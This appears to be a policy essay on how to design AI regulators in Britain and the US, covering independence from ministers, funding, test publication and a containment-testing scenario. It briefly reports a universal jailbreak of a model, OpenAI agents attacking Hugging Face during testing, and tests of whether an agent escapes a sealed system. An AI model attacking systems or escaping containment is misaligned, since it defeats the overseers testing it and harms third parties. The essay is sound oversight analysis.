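Some growth hardly needs the regulator. The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), cites OECD estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to the growth of British labour productivity. It calculates that the economy could be up to £400 billion larger after ten years. In proportion, the lowest estimate would give about £120 billion. The committee thinks Britain will get these gains only if it spreads AI throughout the economy. Hospitals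 and builders can do a lot of that with models that have already passed testing.

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want any new US policy to target only AI development that could cause serious and irreversible harm, and to slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible. A government that followed this advice could promote adoption vigorously while its regulator restrained a few developers. Safety and growth would still conflict whenever the newest model was also the one a company most wanted to sell.

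### Limits on ministers

Many laws let ministers give a regulator directions. If ministers must put each direction in writing, give reasons and publish it the same day, Parliament can hold them responsible for the result. The American government did nearly the opposite with its June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) points out that officials lifted the controls, along with a reported limit on OpenAI's next model, within weeks through informal negotiations. When negotiations are private, outsiders can't easily tell what a company fixed or what it promised in return.

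Publishing directions to the regulator also has drawbacks. Some directions will rest on secret intelligence, so a small parliamentary committee might have to read the full version while the public gets a summary. Ministers who dislike publishing may also hint at what they want by phone, and a register of their contacts with the regulator would include only the hints that somebody wrote down.

A legislature could also let ministers order a regulator to be stricter but never more lenient. In November 2026, an expert panel in California recommended a power of this kind, which would let the state order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency (Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026)). Ministers could act quickly under such a power, but they couldn't use it to get a favoured company's model approved. They could still use it to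 punish a company that had criticised the government, so the law would need to make them publish their reasons and let the company challenge the order quickly in court.

Giving the regulator's head a single long term, such as seven years, makes it harder for the government to replace someone who says no, but a poor head may then stay for the whole term. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, Congress probably can't protect the head of a federal body that licenses AI models from removal this way.

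Protecting a regulator's funding takes more than keeping its budget at the same figure, because rising costs can reduce what that budget buys without any minister announcing a cut. Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission has had a budget of £17.1 million since 2012, and its representative told MPs and peers that this amounted to a 35% cut (Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*). On that estimate, it would need about £26 million to do what £17.1 million paid for in 2012. A levy on developers that rose with their spending on training would protect the regulator's funding better, although the regulator would lose money if it slowed that spending.

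### What outsiders get to see

A regulator with two goals can use good results on one to hide poor results on the other. Separate reports on safety and growth make this harder, especially if they go to different parliamentary committees. The growth report could cover jobs and licensing times. The safety report could list each case where managers overruled their own testers, each test that finished after the decision it was meant to inform, and each near miss. Officials can still manipulate these figures, for example by persuading testers not to record their objections.

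A government could also make it a legal rule that the testing body publishes its results without asking ministers, so that a minister could not hold back bad news about a company that is about to build a data centre. Britain's AI Security Institute has already published awkward findings without such a rule. It tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before launch and reported a "universal jailbreak", a method of getting round the model's safeguards on almost any topic, according to Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*. The rule would matter most when ministers wanted to keep a finding quiet.

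A full report could teach attackers how to repeat the jailbreak, so the institute could publish the verdict and the date of the test immediately, and the method after the developer had fixed the fault. Companies that share models voluntarily might also stop if every fault became public, so the publication rule works much better if the institute has a legal right to access the models.

### Two committees' plans for Britain

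The business committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. Under its plan, ministers would decide which risks society should accept, the AI Security Institute would supply technical evidence, and a new regulator would enforce the limits. The Society for Computers & Law says the regulator could require independent checks of a company's safety claims, pause dangerous training and testing, delay or ban a release, and suspend a service. The powers over training and testing matter because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, when there was no release to delay.

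This plan keeps promotion away from the body that makes the decision, but a government that wants AI investment still sets the level of acceptable risk. That is democratic, but it also gives the government an easy way to help a company. The committee partly anticipates this problem, and wants the public and Parliament to know who sets the limits, on what evidence, and what right there is to challenge them.

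The committee also hopes that Britain will export "AI assurance", meaning services that test AI and vouch for it. That industry would benefit from strict rules, so promoting it conflicts with safety less than promoting developers would. But the regulator may have to reject an incompetent testing firm, and this would be harder if it were also responsible for the firm's export sales, so another part of government should promote the exports.

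The Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), proposes a broader, independent body that would have a basis in statute and cover AI in every sector. According to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*, its jobs would include approving high-risk systems before use, withdrawing dangerous ones, writing codes of practice, punishing companies and ordering remedies for individuals. The AI Security Institute would also gain a basis in statute, and developers of powerful models would have to submit them for testing.

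Such a body could suffer from effort substitution even without a growth mandate. If it received 20,000 complaints a year about automated decisions on jobs and benefits, it might make its tests for rare disasters slightly less thorough to keep up, because each complaint has a named victim and a date by which somebody expects an answer. The committee's plan for the institute would help because a separate team would still work mainly on the most powerful models.

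Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, warn that a single AI regulator might not understand how differently hospitals and law firms use AI, and might impose the same rules on both. Britain already has at least 13 regulators whose work touches on AI, as Computer Weekly reported in February. Leaving most uses to them and having a new body oversee only the most capable models would address this objection, but it would leave the gaps between regulators that the human rights committee complains about.

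*From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) proposes something closer to that narrower body, a flexible, principles-based regulator to oversee the most advanced AI development in Britain. A principle might require developers to control severe risks and leave the choice of tests to the regulator, so Parliament wouldn't need to pass a new Act whenever models changed. The human rights committee also prefers broad principles in statute and details in codes, according to *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026). But the looser the rule, the more easily an official under pressure can find that a model satisfies it, so a regulator applying broad principles needs stronger protection from ministers than one applying detailed rules.

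Both committees argue that safeguards are compatible with growth. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told the human rights committee in February that people too often see a trade-off between adoption and safety (UK Parliament). If ministers believe this, they have little reason to give the regulator a growth objective, because the regulator would already serve growth by doing its safety work well.

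### American plans and the president's reach

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that oversees stockbrokers. The brokers fund FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it. Under the proposal, AI companies would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Taking part would be voluntary at first, but would later be required to release a model in the United States. Within days, the White House was reviewing a similar plan, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*.

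Industry money could pay salaries that a government can't, and politicians couldn't cut it in a bad year. But it risks a conflict of interest like that of the credit-rating agencies before 2008, which took fees from the companies whose debt they rated. FINRA reduces this risk by giving public members a majority on its board, though they can acquire conflicts of interest too. Experts at the Council on Foreign Relations propose letting companies pay for shared testing equipment but using only neutral money to pay for writing the standards. This seems a good division, since a company has much more to gain from influencing what counts as a pass than from funding better tests for everyone.

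Ramzanali and Lenhart object that FINRA works only because it is backed by nearly a century of securities law and overseen by the SEC. AI has no comparable body of law or overseer. They also cite Better Markets, a campaign group, which found little evidence that FINRA polices brokers adequately even with that support.

Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, would avoid a federal regulator. He argues that after *Slaughter* the president can dismiss the head of any new AI agency, so companies should answer to an independent standards board and to auditors who check that they meet its standards. He takes the design from accounting. In 1973 professional bodies set up a committee in London to write international accounting standards, and for about 25 years it operated like a club. The SEC then refused to recognise its standards unless it changed. From 2001 it was a board whose members worked full-time,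 gave up their ties to firms and drew salaries from a foundation they did not control. Since 2009 securities regulators have been able to veto appointments, but they have no other power over the board. More than 140 jurisdictions now require companies to use its standards.

The president could not dismiss anyone on such a board. But the accounting board became independent because a government agency insisted on it, and its standards bind companies because governments require them. An AI board would need the same government backing. The courts have tied FINRA's legitimacy to supervision by the SEC, so if Congress made a private board's AI standards compulsory, it would probably have to let a federal agency supervise the board, which would put the president back in charge of the last step.

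Another problem is that auditors want repeat business. Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors were "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies. California's expert panel therefore suggested that the state license auditors and consider assigning them to companies (CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*). The president can't dismiss California's officials, but Congress could override the state's law. According to Ramzanali and Lenhart, a draft federal bill that Anthropic shared privately with lawmakers would have overridden several kinds of state AI law and let companies pay their own evaluators. Anthropic has since promised to rewrite parts of the draft.

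Ramzanali and Lenhart want one expert agency to enforce rules on safety, competition and data protection because the problems are connected. Companies train models on personal data, run them on a few firms' cloud computers and sell them through search engines and app stores that those same firms often own. One agency could see all of this, but it would have several missions, some of which conflict. For example, Anthropic's chief executive has asked for a narrow exemption from competition law so that rival developers can coordinate on safety. The chair of the Federal Trade Commission said he was "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek such exemptions while lobbying for regulation, according to Mondaq. That argument now takes place in public, but if one agency handled both issues, two of its divisions might settle it in an internal meeting.

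Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, opposes any single licensing body in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*. He thinks the risks are too varied for one body to handle and that it would attract pressure from both the industry and its opponents. He would rely more on private firms to verify safety claims. This would spread power across more organizations, but someone would still need the authority to stop a company that fails verification.

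### A national champion asks to release early

Suppose a government has given £500 million of computing power to the country's leading AI developer. The company wants to release an agent, a model that carries out long tasks by itself, before a foreign rival does. Containment tests check whether the agent breaks out of a sealed computer system. The standard requires 95% confidence that it escapes in fewer than 1 in 200 runs, which takes about 600 runs without an escape. After 300 runs without an escape, with six weeks of testing left, the company asks to release the agent now.

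The clean record is weaker evidence than it sounds, because an agent that escaped on average once in every 100 runs, twice the limit, would still have about a 5% chance of completing 300 runs without an escape.

| | Business committee's plan | FINRA-style body, once compulsory | Single agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The new regulator | The industry-funded body | The agency's leaders |
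| On what grounds | Ministers' limit and the institute's evidence | The body's own testing standard | Safety, competition and data protection |
| Who could overrule them | A court, or ministers by changing the limit | The federal supervisor and, through it, the president | A court, or the president by dismissing them |

Under the business committee's plan, the regulator should refuse. Neither the £500 million nor the foreign rival is legally relevant. But if ministers raise the limit to 1 in 100, the agent will pass immediately, unless the law applies looser limits only to later applications. A safety group should also be able to challenge an approval as easily as the company can challenge a refusal.

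Six more weeks won't fit into a 30-day review, so the FINRA-style body must either extend the review or decide without the evidence. The company's competitors may also have seats on the body's board. One might favour delay because it wants to launch first, while another might favour release because it expects to ask for the same treatment next year, and neither motive concerns containment. Until the scheme became compulsory, the company could release the agent whatever the body decided.

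The single agency might approve the release even if it gave no weight to investment. Competition is also one of its legal goals, and if the foreign rival already dominates the market, every week of delay helps that rival. Congress could prevent approval on these grounds by ranking safety first in release decisions, or by letting only the safety division make them.

Any of the three could look for a partial release. While the testers finish the remaining 300 runs, the company might sell the model as a chatbot that can't run programs. This would bring in some of the revenue early, but the testers would first have to agree that the chatbot could not escape in the same way.

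### Poor, uninformed and easily ignored

The main objection to separation is that a regulator with no role in promoting growth will lack support. Ministers will underfund it, companies will tell it nothing, and everyone will ignore its warnings.

Several regulators told the human rights committee that a lack of resources was a bigger obstacle than a lack of powers (Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK*). A regulator that helped to bring in investment would probably find it easier to ask the Treasury for more funding. But it would also have a reason to favour the work that brings in money, as the Minerals Management Service did with its oil revenue. A levy set in statute would fund a safety body without creating that incentive, provided the legislature sets it high enough.

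The shortage of knowledge is harder to fix. Private companies own nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power, and nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector (Hatheway, 2026, *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*). Adding a growth mandate wouldn't change either figure. Friendly relations with companies haven't always secured access to their models either. MPs reported in 2024, when access depended entirely on goodwill, that the British institute couldn't get some developers' models before release (Rowe, in *MPs on AI*). Outsiders can learn a lot once they have access. Gadinis notes that METR, which doesn't promote anyone's products, had a month with unreleased models at four companies this spring, but those companies chose to let it in. A regulator with a legal right of access wouldn't need an invitation, though it would still have to pay its testers well enough to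 keep them.

A regulator that can block a release has power over any company that wants to sell in that market, but ministers can ignore it because they may set the acceptable risk without taking anyone's advice. A legislature could require them to answer the regulator's published advice within two months and explain any disagreement. That would make silence embarrassing, but governments can tolerate some embarrassment. The British government had two months to respond to the human rights committee's report, and Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* records that the deadline passed with no commitments.
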